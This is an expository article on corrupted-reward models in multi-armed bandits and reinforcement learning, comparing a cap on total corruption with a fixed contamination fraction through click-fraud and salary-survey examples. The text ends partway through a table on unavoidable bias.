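# Total corruption budgets and contamination fractions in bandits and reinforcement learning

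## Background on bandits, reinforcement learning and corrupted rewards

Bandit and reinforcement learning algorithms learn to make decisions by trying an action, observing a numerical reward that measures how well it turned out, and adjusting their later choices. If someone falsifies some of the rewards, an algorithm can settle on a bad action. To prove anything about learning under these conditions, theorists have to limit what the falsifier, called the adversary, can do. Most of the literature uses one of two limits, either a cap on the total change over all rounds or a fixed probability (or fraction) of false samples. A common view is that the cap suits learning while acting, while the fraction suits identifying the best action or learning from previously collected data. Testing that view requires some background on the uncorrupted problems.

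### The stochastic bandit

The simplest model is the stochastic multi-armed bandit, described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019). A learner has K options, called arms, and T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In each round the learner picks one arm and observes a reward between 0 and 1, drawn from a fixed distribution for that arm. The learner does not know the distributions and never sees what rewards the other arms would have given. A website choosing which ad to show faces this problem, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. If it always shows the same ad, it cannot discover a better one, but each time it tries a worse ad, it can expect fewer clicks.

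Suppose there are two ads, and users click on the first 60% of the time and on the second 50% of the time. (Real click rates are far lower, but these numbers keep the arithmetic easy.) The gap Δ of the second ad is the difference in true means, here 0.1. Regret adds up the gaps of the arms the learner actually played:

R(T) = μ\*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

where μ\* is the mean of the best arm and μ(a_t) the mean of the arm played in round t. Over a million rounds, a learner that shows the two ads equally often has a regret of 50,000 clicks. The formula contains true means only, so it keeps its meaning when the observed rewards are false. This is clean regret, or "regret" for short.

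### Why regret grows like log T or like √T

The average of n independent rewards typically misses the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Slivkins uses a confidence interval of the observed average plus or minus √(2 log T/n), where T is the number of rounds. For a fixed n, the true mean lies outside this interval with probability at most 2/T⁴, which is small enough to ignore over the whole run.

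One algorithm alternates between the two arms until their intervals no longer overlap, then permanently drops the arm with the lower average. With T at one million, the half-width of each interval falls to 0.05 after about 11,000 pulls per arm. If the averages are 0.1 apart, the intervals then stop overlapping, and the learner has lost about 11,000 × 0.1 = 1,100 clicks. If the gap were only 0.05, separating the arms would take about 44,000 pulls per arm, and the learner would lose about 2,200 clicks. In general, the learner needs on the order of log T/Δ² pulls to reject a bad arm and loses Δ on each, so its regret is of order log T/Δ. With more arms, the regret is the sum of this term over the bad arms. The UCB ("upper confidence bound") algorithm always plays the arm whose interval has the highest upper end, and it achieves the same rate without ever dropping an arm.

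The expression log T/Δ grows without bound as the gap Δ shrinks, but the actual regret does not, because a learner that plays a nearly optimal arm loses almost nothing per round. Slivkins therefore splits the arms by a threshold on the gap. Arms with gaps below the threshold add at most the threshold times T to the regret in total, and each arm above it adds at most about log T divided by the threshold. Choosing the threshold to make the two totals equal gives regret of order √(KT log T) for any gaps, and a refined algorithm by Audibert and Bubeck removes the logarithm.

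Neither rate can be improved much. In the worst case, one arm beats the rest by a gap Δ of about √(K/T). Finding that arm takes on the order of K/Δ² samples, which is the entire horizon, so any algorithm suffers regret of order √(KT) on some instance of this kind. With two arms and a million rounds, the gap is about 0.0014 and the loss about 1,400 clicks. For a fixed instance, Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that an algorithm that does reasonably well on every instance must have regret of at least order log T. Results about corruption are compared with these two uncorrupted rates, log T/Δ for a given instance and √(KT) in the worst case.

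### Naming the best arm

Regret counts every mistake the learner makes while sampling, whereas in best-arm identification only the final answer matters. This fits a clinical trial or a software test that ends in one decision. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) treats the two dominant versions of the problem. In the fixed-confidence version, the learner decides when to stop, must be right with a prescribed probability such as 99%, and tries to use few samples. In the fixed-budget version, the number of samples is fixed and the learner tries to make the probability of error small. This budget is a number of samples and is unrelated to the corruption budget.

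Theory has gone further for fixed confidence than for a fixed budget. According to Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, Garivier and Kaufmann settled the asymptotic difficulty of the fixed-confidence problem in 2016. They found a lower bound on the expected number of samples for each instance, and one algorithm that asymptotically attains it on all of them. Goldberger proves that no such measure of difficulty exists when the number of samples is fixed and there are three or more arms. The proof compares algorithms with a hypothetical strategy that knows the means in advance and samples each arm in the best fixed proportion. Every algorithm does worse than that strategy on some instance. With ten arms, the exponential decay rate of the algorithm's error probability on that instance is at most about 78% of the strategy's.

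A learner with low regret can also name a good arm by picking one of its past rounds at random and naming the arm it played then. The expected shortfall of that answer is exactly the regret divided by T, about 0.001 in the two-ad example. But low regret requires playing bad arms rarely, so the learner gets too few comparisons to be certain which arm is best. A learner that only has to name the best arm can keep sampling both ads.

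### Decisions that change what comes next

In a bandit, today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's options. But when a doctor treats a patient over several visits, each drug changes the patient's condition at the next visit. The standard model for such problems is the episodic Markov decision process, in which each episode has H steps. At each step the learner observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, the action and the step. A policy assigns an action to every state and step, and its value is the expected total reward over an episode. Regret here is the best policy's value minus the value of the policy the learner used, summed over episodes.

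When there are very many states, a learner cannot estimate each one separately. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies a linear version of the problem, in which a known list of d numbers, the features, describes each pair of state and action. The reward is a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. The expected total reward from taking an action and then following any fixed policy is therefore a weighted sum of the features too, so the learner has d weights to estimate per step, however many states there are. With one step per episode (H = 1), the model reduces to a linear bandit.

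Their algorithm fits the weights by least squares and, like UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty. It achieves regret of order √(d³H³T), up to logarithmic factors, where T counts steps across all episodes. The square root of T arises for the same reason as before, because the error along any direction in feature space shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations in that direction. The instance-dependent rate also carries over. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) proves that the same algorithm has a regret bound that grows with log T divided by the smallest gap between actions. Later work, such as *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022), brought the worst-case rate close to the best possible.

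### Learning from records

So far the learner has chosen its own actions, which is what "online" means in this field. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that this is often unacceptable when patients, students or customers are part of the environment, because no accurate simulator exists and an untrained algorithm would experiment on real people. Offline learning instead uses a dataset already collected, such as a log of a hospital's ordinary decisions. Because the learner takes no actions, it is judged by the suboptimality of the policy it returns instead of by regret. Suboptimality is how much less that policy is worth than the best one.

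An offline learner also cannot collect more data. Suppose the website's records contain 11,000 showings of the first ad and ten of the second. The average for the second ad will typically be off by about 0.16, which is more than the gap of 0.1 between the ads. Coverage is how well a dataset samples the states and actions that matter for the policy sought. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) describes it as whether the data hold enough information about an optimal or near-optimal policy. Some guarantees need data that cover every policy, which a hospital's logs are unlikely to do, while others need data that cover only one good policy. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, obtain guarantees without assuming full coverage by subtracting a penalty from uncertain estimates. This reverses the optimism of UCB, since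 an offline learner should avoid the poorly sampled actions that UCB would lead an online learner to try.

### Two kinds of false reward

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) uses click fraud as its main example. A bot repeatedly makes searches that trigger a certain ad but never clicks on it, so the ad looks unpopular and the platform shows a competitor's ad instead. Most of the traffic is genuine, but the bot's operator can time the fake searches to do the most harm.

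The elimination algorithm is most vulnerable to corruption in the early rounds. In the two-ad example, suppose bots turn every early reward of the better ad into a 0. After about 440 showings of each ad, the worse ad's interval lies entirely above the better ad's, and the learner permanently drops the better ad. The bots have removed about 265 clicks, but the learner loses nearly 100,000 clicks over the million rounds. Lykouris and colleagues point out that, in general, corrupting on the order of log T early rounds is enough to make the algorithm eliminate the best arm. UCB is also fragile. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) notes that UCB's regret can grow in proportion to T once total corruption exceeds the order of log T.

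Click fraud also shows why clean regret is the sensible measure. Lykouris and colleagues computed regret from the corrupted rewards. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, compute it from the true means, arguing that with click fraud or fake reviews, the learner's performance on the fake traffic doesn't matter. Recent work such as *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) also evaluates regret on clean rewards. In the bandit setting of Gupta and colleagues, switching between the two measures changes the regret by at most a constant times the total corruption, so the choice matters most when corruption is heavy.

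The second case is a survey with unreliable answers but no attacker. In *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018) imagine Pat, a young researcher who wants to join the highest-paying department and surveys academics about their salaries. Some respondents hide their income, some make currency conversion errors, and some give a yearly figure instead of a monthly one. Departments are the arms and answers are the samples. Pat wants to identify the department with the highest true median income, using as few questions as possible. The target is the median because false answers can be arbitrarily large, so a few of them can shift an average by any amount. For the same reason, a running total of rewards means little, and Altschuler and colleagues reject cumulative regret as a goal in their setting.

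For click fraud, Lykouris and colleagues set a corruption budget C, which limits the total amount by which the adversary may change rewards over all rounds but not when it changes them. For the survey, Altschuler and colleagues let each answer be false with a fixed probability ε, the contamination fraction, and don't limit how far a false answer is from the truth. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) lists both kinds of work as ways of relating regret to the amount of corruption.

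The two limits can allow the same number of false rewards but have very different effects. Over a million rounds, a budget of 1,000 and a probability of one in a thousand both allow about 1,000 changes from click to no click. With the budget, the adversary can use 265 of its changes early, which is enough to ruin the elimination algorithm. If each reward is instead false with probability one in a thousand, independently of the others, the adversary controls on average fewer than one of the roughly 900 rounds in which that attack takes place.

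## A cap on the total corruption

Lykouris and colleagues limit the total corruption, which they measure by adding up the largest change to any arm's reward in each round.

1. The learner chooses a probability for each arm.
2. Every arm generates a true reward between 0 and 1 from its fixed distribution.
3. The adversary sees these rewards, the learner's probabilities and the full history of earlier rounds. It may replace any of the rewards with another number between 0 and 1.
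4. The learner draws an arm according to its probabilities and observes the altered reward of that arm only.

The adversary therefore knows how likely the learner is to play each arm, but not which one it will play. If r_t(a) is the true reward of arm a in round t and r̃_t(a) the altered one, the corruption in that round is

c_t = max over arms a of |r̃_t(a) − r_t(a)|

and the budget requires c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ≤ C.

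For an example with partial changes, suppose the website shows one of two video ads, A or B, and the reward is the share of the video the visitor watches. Six rounds might go as follows.

| Round | True rewards (A, B) | Altered rewards (A, B) | Ad shown | Learner observes | Corruption c_t | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.5 | A | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0, 0.3 | 0.0, 0.3 | A | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
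| 3 | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.8 | B | 0.8 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2 | B | 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.9 | B | 0.9 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| 6 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.49, 0.7 | A | 0.49 | 0.01 | 2.31 |

In round 3 the adversary changes both rewards, but only the larger change, 0.3, counts against its budget. In round 4 it uses 0.5 without effect, because the learner shows ad B and never sees the false reward for A. With a budget of 2.5, it would now have 0.19 left. The learner's average rewards are 0.43 for A and 0.63 for B, but the true rewards from the same showings average 0.77 for A and 0.40 for B.

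This is still a standard definition. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) uses it. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli, 2026) also uses it, taking the maximum over the actions available in each round.

### Amount versus count

The budget limits the total size of the changes to the rewards, not the number of rewards changed. Changing one reward from 1 (a full view) to 0 (no view) uses 1 unit of the budget, and so does lowering a hundred rewards by 0.01 each. If one ad is shown a hundred times, either attack lowers its average reward by 0.01. With a budget of 1, the adversary could change every reward in a million rounds by a millionth each.

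Some papers instead limit the number of corrupted rounds. Each round adds at most 1 to the total corruption, so an adversary limited to C corrupted rounds also stays within a budget of C, and any guarantee for the budget also holds for the count. The converse fails because an adversary with a small budget can corrupt every round slightly. Gupta and colleagues introduce their problem with a count and then adopt the more general measure, the total amount of corruption. They return to the count only to define a version of regret that excludes the corrupted rounds, which would make little sense if every round could be slightly corrupted.

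The count of corrupted rounds was still in use in 2026. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) studies a learner that receives information called the context, such as a visitor's browsing history, before each choice. The adversary first chooses at most C rounds in which it may change both the context and the rewards. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) considers a seller who posts a price and learns only whether the buyer accepted. Because each yes-or-no answer is either right or wrong, the natural measure of corruption is the number of wrong answers.

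Some arguments also work only when the cap is on the number of corrupted observations rather than the total amount of corruption. When the seller knows C, Castiglioni and Stradi divide past observations into 2C + 1 disjoint sets. At most C of these sets can contain a corrupted observation, so most of the sets are clean. If the feedback were numerical and C limited the total amount of corruption, the adversary could change every observation slightly and leave no set clean.

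Measuring corruption by amount only makes sense if rewards have a known range, which the answers in the salary survey do not. If the range is known, the learner can replace any reward outside it with the nearest possible value. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) uses this step to reduce unbounded corruption to the bounded case.

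### Which changes the budget charges for

Researchers also disagree about which arms should count. The same six rounds give quite different totals.

| Measure of corruption | Total for the six rounds |
|---|---|
| Largest change in each round, summed (the budget C) | 2.31 |
| Changes to ad A only | 1.81 |
| Changes to ad B only | 0.70 |
| Changes to both ads, summed | 2.51 |
| Changes to the ad shown | 1.71 |
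| Number of corrupted rounds | 5 |

A per-arm budget adds up the changes to each arm separately and caps the largest total, here 1.81. This total never exceeds the sum of the rounds' largest changes, and with K arms it can be K times smaller if the adversary attacks the arms in rotation. Gupta and colleagues state their result using the usual sum, but in their proof they divide the run into blocks and add up the changes to each arm separately within each block. The per-arm totals are enough because an arm's average depends only on its own rewards.

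*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* measures corruption in the constraints the learner must respect, such as spending limits. It adds up the changes across all arms, comparing average values instead of individual draws. There is no true constraint to compare with, so the paper measures changes from whichever fixed set of values makes the total smallest.

Counting only the corruption of the arm played makes the adversary much stronger for a given budget. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is equivalent to letting the adversary see the learner's choice before acting. Such an adversary can plan a change for every arm in advance, but only the change to the arm played counts against its budget. The paper calls this strong corruption, and calls corruption under the usual budget weak corruption.

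Suppose the learner plays an arm with probability 0.01 and multiplies the observed reward by 100 to compensate for the rare sampling, as many algorithms do. A strong adversary can wait until the learner plays that arm and then change its reward by 1, which moves the learner's running estimate by 100. A weak adversary has to choose its change before the learner picks an arm, and the change counts against its budget whether or not the learner plays that arm. On average it uses 100 units of budget before one change affects an observed reward, so each unit moves the estimate by only 1. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* identifies this amplification as the main difficulty with strong corruption.

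Randomness protects the learner only while its choices are hard to predict. If an algorithm is deterministic, the adversary knows the next arm and can use its whole budget on rewards the learner will observe. Liu and colleagues prove that deterministic algorithms therefore cannot achieve the best possible regret against weak corruption in linear bandits.

When several learners share data, the effect of a change can also exceed the amount counted against the corruption budget. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits (2026)* studies a team of N learners that send one another every observation. A false reward then enters N records but counts only once against the adversary's budget.

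Another measure gives more weight to short bursts of corruption. Wei and colleagues consider √(T·(c₁² + … + c_T²)) alongside the plain sum. The two are equal if the corruption is the same in every round. If the adversary makes a change of 1 in a single round out of a million, the plain sum is 1 and the square-root measure is 1,000. The square-root measure is closer to those in work on misspecified models, where the usual concern is a small error in every round. Wei and colleagues also measure changes in expected rewards instead of in the rewards drawn. By their measure, lowering an ad's click probability from 0.6 to 0.5 is a corruption of 0.1 per round. Deleting one click in six has the same effect and the same average corruption, but measured by the rewards drawn, the corruption is 1 in rounds where a click is deleted and 0 in the others. For Markov decision processes, they measure the change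 in the Bellman operator, which adds the expected reward of an action to the expected value of the next state, so one number covers both false rewards and altered transitions.

### The cap and what the adversary actually spends

Lykouris and colleagues require the total corruption to stay within C for every possible outcome of the random rewards and the learner's random choices. Gupta and colleagues instead define C as the total corruption that the adversary actually introduces. This amount is random, and their regret bound depends on its realised value.

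In the click-fraud attack on the first 440 showings of the better ad, the adversary deletes about 265 clicks on average, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the total is almost always between 230 and 300. But all 440 visitors could click, so a cap that holds on every run would have to be 440. A guarantee in terms of realised corruption is more informative here because its corruption term counts only the clicks that the adversary deleted.

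Realised corruption also depends on the learner. An adversary that attacks only when the learner is likely to show the better ad will add more corruption against a learner that often favours that ad. Two algorithms facing the same adversary, or two runs of one algorithm, can therefore have different values of C.

The adversary can always respect a strict cap C on the total corruption by stopping when its budget runs out. Stopping early complicates proofs that some amount of regret is unavoidable, because such proofs usually have the adversary follow a simple random plan to the end. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits (2026)* handles this with a plan whose total corruption is at most C/4 on average. By Markov's inequality, the adversary then completes the plan without reaching the cap with probability at least 3/4.

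### When to spend, and on which arm

Suppose the adversary lowers the observed rewards of ad A by a total of 10 units at the start. The ad's observed average is then too low by 0.5 after 20 showings, by 0.01 after 1,000, and by 0.0001 after 100,000. The final error would be the same if the adversary had lowered the rewards later. Early corruption does more harm only because the learner may stop showing the ad before the error fades.

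A cap on total corruption lets the adversary concentrate it in any rounds, which earlier models ruled out. Gupta and colleagues describe a "moderately contaminated" regime in which corruption can never shrink the gap between arms by more than a constant factor at any point. They note that this excludes almost any corruption in the early stages of learning. If the learner instead knows that all corruption falls within the first C rounds, it can discard the bad data by restarting each time the number of rounds doubles, even without knowing C. The general budget makes neither assumption, so the learner has to guard against both early and late attacks.

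Corruption under the budget does not have to be malicious either. Lykouris and colleagues mention a restaurant that becomes less pleasant during construction next door. The bad reviews all fall in one period, but their total effect can still be small.

The adversary can also choose which arms to corrupt, and the usual definition of total corruption counts only the largest change in each round. Changing two arms at once can therefore use less of the budget than changing one. Suppose we measure changes in expected rewards for the earlier ads, which have click probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. Lowering the first by 0.05 and raising the second by 0.05 makes the ads look identical and adds 0.05 per round to the total. Closing the gap by changing only one ad would add 0.1 per round.

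### How the budget grows with the horizon

Theorists usually study what happens as the number of rounds T increases, so they need to say how the budget C changes with T. The three standard cases are a constant budget, a budget that grows like √T and a budget that grows like T. In the table below, all three budgets start at 100, and the percentages are the corruption rate C/T.

| Rounds T | Constant: C = 100 | C = √T | C = T/100 |
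|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| 1,000,000 | 100 (0.01%) | 1,000 (0.1%) | 10,000 (1%) |
| 100,000,000 | 100 (0.0001%) | 10,000 (0.01%) | 1,000,000 (1%) |

A single run of 10,000 rounds with a budget of 100 fits all three columns, because the growth rate describes how the budget changes as the number of rounds T increases. The realistic rate depends on the source of the corruption. A competitor who pays for one batch of fake traffic has a constant budget. If bots make up a steady share of all visitors, the budget grows in proportion to T. This case is closest to a fixed contamination fraction.

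The adversary uses 0.05 of its budget in each round that it makes the two ads look identical. With a constant budget of 100, it can hide the difference for 2,000 rounds, however long the run. With a budget of √T, it can hide the difference for 20,000 rounds in a run of a million (2%) and 200,000 rounds in a run of a hundred million (0.2%). With T/100, it can hide the difference for a fifth of the run at every horizon. With T/20, it can do so for the whole run, so no algorithm can tell which ad is better.

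While the ads look alike, a learner that shows them equally often loses 0.05 clicks per round on average, so its loss is about equal to the total corruption the adversary has used. Worst-case regret is already of order √T without corruption, so √T is a natural dividing line for C. Some older bounds contain C² instead of C, and Wei and colleagues point out that these bounds are vacuous once C reaches √T, since C² is then as large as T.

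An adversary with a budget proportional to T can defeat any learner, even when the gap is as large as possible. Gupta and colleagues give an example with two arms, one whose reward is always 1 and one whose reward is always 0. In each round the adversary tosses a fair coin and swaps the two rewards if it comes up heads. The total corruption is T/2 on average, and each arm then gives a reward of 1 half the time, so the learner can't tell which arm is better.

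## A fixed chance that each sample is false

The contamination fraction comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are wrong. Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted in 1992), considered how to estimate the centre of a normal distribution when some observations come from another source. If F is the true distribution and G the distribution of false values, each observation follows the mixture

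(1 − ε)F + εG

The statistician knows neither F nor G, and G can be any distribution. *CRIMED* (2023), which studies regret under this model, calls ε the "corruption budget", but ε is a proportion and unrelated to the cap C.

Altschuler and colleagues apply the mixture to bandits. Each time the learner plays an arm, it observes a draw from the arm's true distribution with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise, it observes a value from some other distribution, which may differ between arms and between rounds. Which case occurs is decided independently each time, and the learner never sees which it was. If ε is 0.1 in the salary survey, about 100 of every 1,000 answers are false, and the number is almost always between 70 and 130.

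A fraction of 0.1 is realistic for surveys. *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Niss and Tewari, 2019) cites research in which between 1% and 30% of survey responses were careless, most often 8% to 12%. The same research concluded that careless respondents are generally not a random sample of all respondents, so treating each response as careless independently with a fixed probability is only an approximation.

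### What the adversary may know

Altschuler and colleagues define three adversaries, which differ in what the false values and the coin may depend on.

| Adversary | The false value may depend on | The coin may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Nothing that happens during the run | Nothing |
| Prescient | All true values and coin tosses, past and future, for every arm | Nothing |
| Malicious | The same as for the prescient adversary | The true value of the same sample |

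The oblivious adversary fixes the distributions of false values in advance. It models ordinary recording errors, such as mistakes in a clinical trial or bugs that distort a software test. The prescient adversary models situations where the data already exist but have not yet reached the learner, so someone with access to the whole file can tailor each false value to the rest. The prescient adversary still cannot choose which samples it controls.

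A malicious adversary also has some influence over which samples are false. Altschuler and colleagues give the example of hackers who try harder to falsify samples with certain values. The overall probability that a sample is false must remain ε, but the probability for a particular sample can depend on its true value. With ε at 0.1, for instance, each salary above the median could be falsified with probability 0.2 and those below it never falsified.

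*Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) uses an adversary between the oblivious and the prescient one for contextual bandits. An independent coin toss determines whether each sample is false. If it is, the adversary chooses the false value knowing the context, the learner's action and everything from earlier rounds, but nothing about later ones.

### Limits on the share of false samples

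Huber contamination, in which each sample is independently false with a fixed probability, is easy to confuse with two rules that don't select the false samples at random. The first is chosen-fraction contamination, which Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov (2025), in *LARP*, use to study how a data provider should clean a dataset before releasing it. The adversary inspects all n samples and replaces up to a share ε of them with any values. In a salary survey with 100 answers and ε at 0.1, the adversary could replace the ten highest salaries. If one department had only ten answers, the adversary could replace all of those instead, which is one reason chosen locations can do more harm than random ones.

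The second rule applies while the data arrive. In *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning* (Kapoor, Patel and Kar, 2019), at most a share ε of the rewards observed so far may be false at any time. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) describes the model the same way and adds that this model also bounds the size of each change. Niss and Tewari apply the same limit to each arm separately, but they let the false values be unbounded and let the adversary choose them with full knowledge of the past and future.

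The table compares the three rules over 10,000 rounds with ε at 0.1. The limit on the share so far covers all arms together.

| Rule | False samples in rounds 1–10 | False samples in rounds 1,001–1,100 | False samples in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coin | 1 on average | 10 on average, rarely more than 20 | About 1,000 |
| Chosen fraction of the whole dataset | Up to 10 | Up to 100 | At most 1,000 |
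| Limit on the share so far | At most 1 | Up to 100, if the earlier rounds are clean | At most 1,000 |

Limiting false rewards to 10% of the total after every round prevents the early burst of them that ruins the elimination algorithm, but it still allows a late one. An adversary that leaves the first 1,000 rewards alone can falsify the next 111 in a row. If each reward is instead false independently with probability 0.1, such a run is practically impossible, but the limit can be broken in the first round, since it allows no false rewards before round 10.

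Researchers do not always distinguish these rules. Chen and colleagues describe the setting of Kapoor and colleagues as Huber contamination, but Bogunovic and colleagues consider Huber's model close to a variant in which the limit on the share applies only at the end of the run.

### Why false values can be unbounded

Unlike a corruption budget, the contamination fraction does not limit the size of an error, so an error of a billion dollars counts the same as an error of one dollar. This is useful when nobody knows how large the errors might be. In *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022) describe a beekeeper who compares treatments for varroa mites, a parasite of bees, by counting dead mites by hand. If the weekly count followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 100, its standard deviation would be 10. In the field data they cite, it is more than 200. Some of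 this spread may be real and some may come from miscounting, and the beekeeper cannot bound the size of the miscounts. Basu and colleagues therefore assume only that the true counts have a finite variance and that fewer than half of the observations are false.

If the false values are unbounded, the contaminated distribution may not have a finite mean, so Basu and colleagues also measure regret by the true means. Niss and Tewari explain that if regret were instead the best arm's true rewards minus the observed rewards, a few enormous false rewards would make it hugely negative, however badly the learner had chosen.

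When rewards have a known range, the learner can cut off impossible values, so contamination can move the mean by at most ε times the range. For clicks, which are 0 or 1, this limit is ε, and the mean remains a sensible measure if ε is small compared with the gaps. Altschuler and colleagues show that the mean is much less useful for salaries. If salaries can range from zero to a million dollars and ε is 0.1, contamination can move the mean by roughly 100,000 dollars, enough to hide the differences the survey was meant to find.

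Suppose the true salaries in a department are normally distributed with a mean of 100,000 dollars and a standard deviation of 20,000. If one respondent in ten falsely claims to earn a million, the average answer rises to 190,000, but the median rises to only about 102,800.

### How the median and the trimmed mean work

The median is the middle value after sorting. The trimmed mean drops a share α of the values at each end and averages the rest. Here are ten true salaries, in thousands of dollars:

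82, 88, 91, 95, 98, 102, 105, 109, 112, 118

Their mean and median are both 100, and so is their trimmed mean with α at 0.1, which leaves out 82 and 118. If a false answer of 1,000 replaces the 82, the mean jumps to 191.8, but the median rises only to 103.5 and the trimmed mean to 103.75. A false answer of a billion dollars would give the same median and trimmed mean, because neither depends on how large the largest value is.

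With many answers, we can calculate exactly how far the median moves. Suppose all the false answers are absurdly high, and let x be the observed median. Every answer below x is then true, and true answers make up a share 1 − ε of the total, so

(1 − ε)F(x) = 1/2, which gives F(x) = 1/2 + ε/(2(1 − ε))

where F(x) is the share of true salaries below x. With ε at 0.1, the observed median is the 55.6th percentile of the true salaries. If the false answers are all very low, it is the 44.4th percentile. Altschuler and colleagues prove that no other choice of false values moves it further. The most harmful false value is simply a very large or very small one, so the adversary doesn't need to see the data to produce it. As a result, a prescient adversary can move the median no further than an oblivious one.

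A malicious adversary can raise the median further by falsifying only salaries below the true median and replacing them with very high ones. This removes low salaries as well as adding high ones, so the observed median is the 1/2 + ε quantile of the true salaries, here the 60th percentile. For the normally distributed salaries above, the observed median is off by about 5,100 dollars instead of 2,800.

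These figures depend on many people earning close to the median. If half of a department earned about 60,000 and the other half about 140,000, even a small change in percentile could move the median from one group to the other. The median is also a poor measure for clicks. Two ads with click rates of 2% and 3% both have a median reward of 0, although the second ad's click rate is 50% higher.

The trimmed mean estimates the mean instead, which is what regret depends on. Niss and Tewari prove that if the share trimmed at each end is at least the share of false samples (ε ≤ α < 1/2), its error after n samples is, with high probability, at most

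σ/(1 − 2α) × [√(4 log t/n) + 4α√(6 log t)]

where t is the current round and σ measures the spread of the true rewards, whose tails must be about as thin as a normal distribution's. The first term in the brackets shrinks as samples accumulate. The second remains because a few false values may survive the trimming. If a false value survives at the upper end, the learner has already dropped a share α of the sample above it. That is too many for all the dropped values to be false, so at least one true value is as large as the survivor. False values that survive can therefore be no more extreme than the largest true ones.

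The bound can be very loose. When α is 0.1 and t is 1,000, the second term alone is about 3.2σ, or 64,000 dollars for the salaries above. But under Huber contamination with ε also at 0.1, pushing every false answer to the top would move the trimmed mean by only about 4,300 dollars. The learner also has to choose α without knowing exactly how many samples are false, so it needs at least an upper limit on ε.

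Huber's own estimators, as Minchev and colleagues describe them, choose the centre that minimises a total penalty over all observations. The penalty grows with the square of an observation's distance from the centre up to a threshold and linearly beyond it, so moving a distant observation further away gives it no extra influence. The estimators range from the median, when the threshold is near zero, to the mean, when it is very high. Basu and colleagues use a Huber estimator in UCB in place of the ordinary average.

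### Why ε must stay below one half

If more than half of the answers are false, the adversary controls the middle value and can put the median anywhere. The trimmed mean fails at the same point, because removing half of the sample from each end would leave nothing. An estimator's breakdown point is the share of false data at which it stops giving any guarantee. It is one half for the median and zero for the ordinary mean.

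In general, no estimator can work once ε reaches 1/2. Suppose ε is 1/2, and half of the answers cluster around 80,000 dollars and the other half around 120,000. The lower group may be true and the upper group false, or the reverse, and the data look the same in both cases. Chen and colleagues make this argument for regression, where half of the responses follow one line and half follow another.

### What unlimited data cannot settle

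Even when the chance ε that a sample is false is below one half, the false samples leave an error that more data cannot remove. Altschuler and colleagues show this with a single arm whose true values are uniform on [−1, 1], so the true median is 0. Let c = ε/(1 − ε), which is about 0.111 when ε is 0.1.

1. The true distribution has density 1/2 on [−1, 1]. True samples are 90% of the total, so they contribute a density of 0.45 on this interval.
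2. The adversary spreads its 10% evenly over the two strips from −1.111 to −1 and from 1 to 1.111. Their combined length is 0.222, so the density there is also 0.45.
3. The learner therefore observes a uniform distribution on [−1.111, 1.111].
4. Now suppose the true values are instead uniform on [−0.889, 1.111], with a median of 0.111. They contribute a density of 0.45 on that interval, and the adversary spreads its 10% over the remaining strip from −1.111 to −0.889.
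5. The learner again observes a uniform distribution on [−1.111, 1.111].

The same construction works for any shift of the true distribution by up to c in either direction, so the true median could be anywhere from −0.111 to 0.111 without changing the observed distribution. Even given that the true distribution is uniform with a width of 2, a learner cannot do better than to guess 0, which can be off by up to 0.111. Even an oblivious adversary, the weakest of the three, can cause this.

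This remaining error is the unavoidable bias U. For the uniform distribution on an interval of length 2, U = ε/(1 − ε) against an oblivious or prescient adversary. This matches the percentile calculation, in which the observed median moves by a share ε/(2(1 − ε)) of the distribution. A malicious adversary moves the median by a share ε, so U = 2ε.

| Contamination fraction ε | U, oblivious or prescient | U, malicious |
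|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
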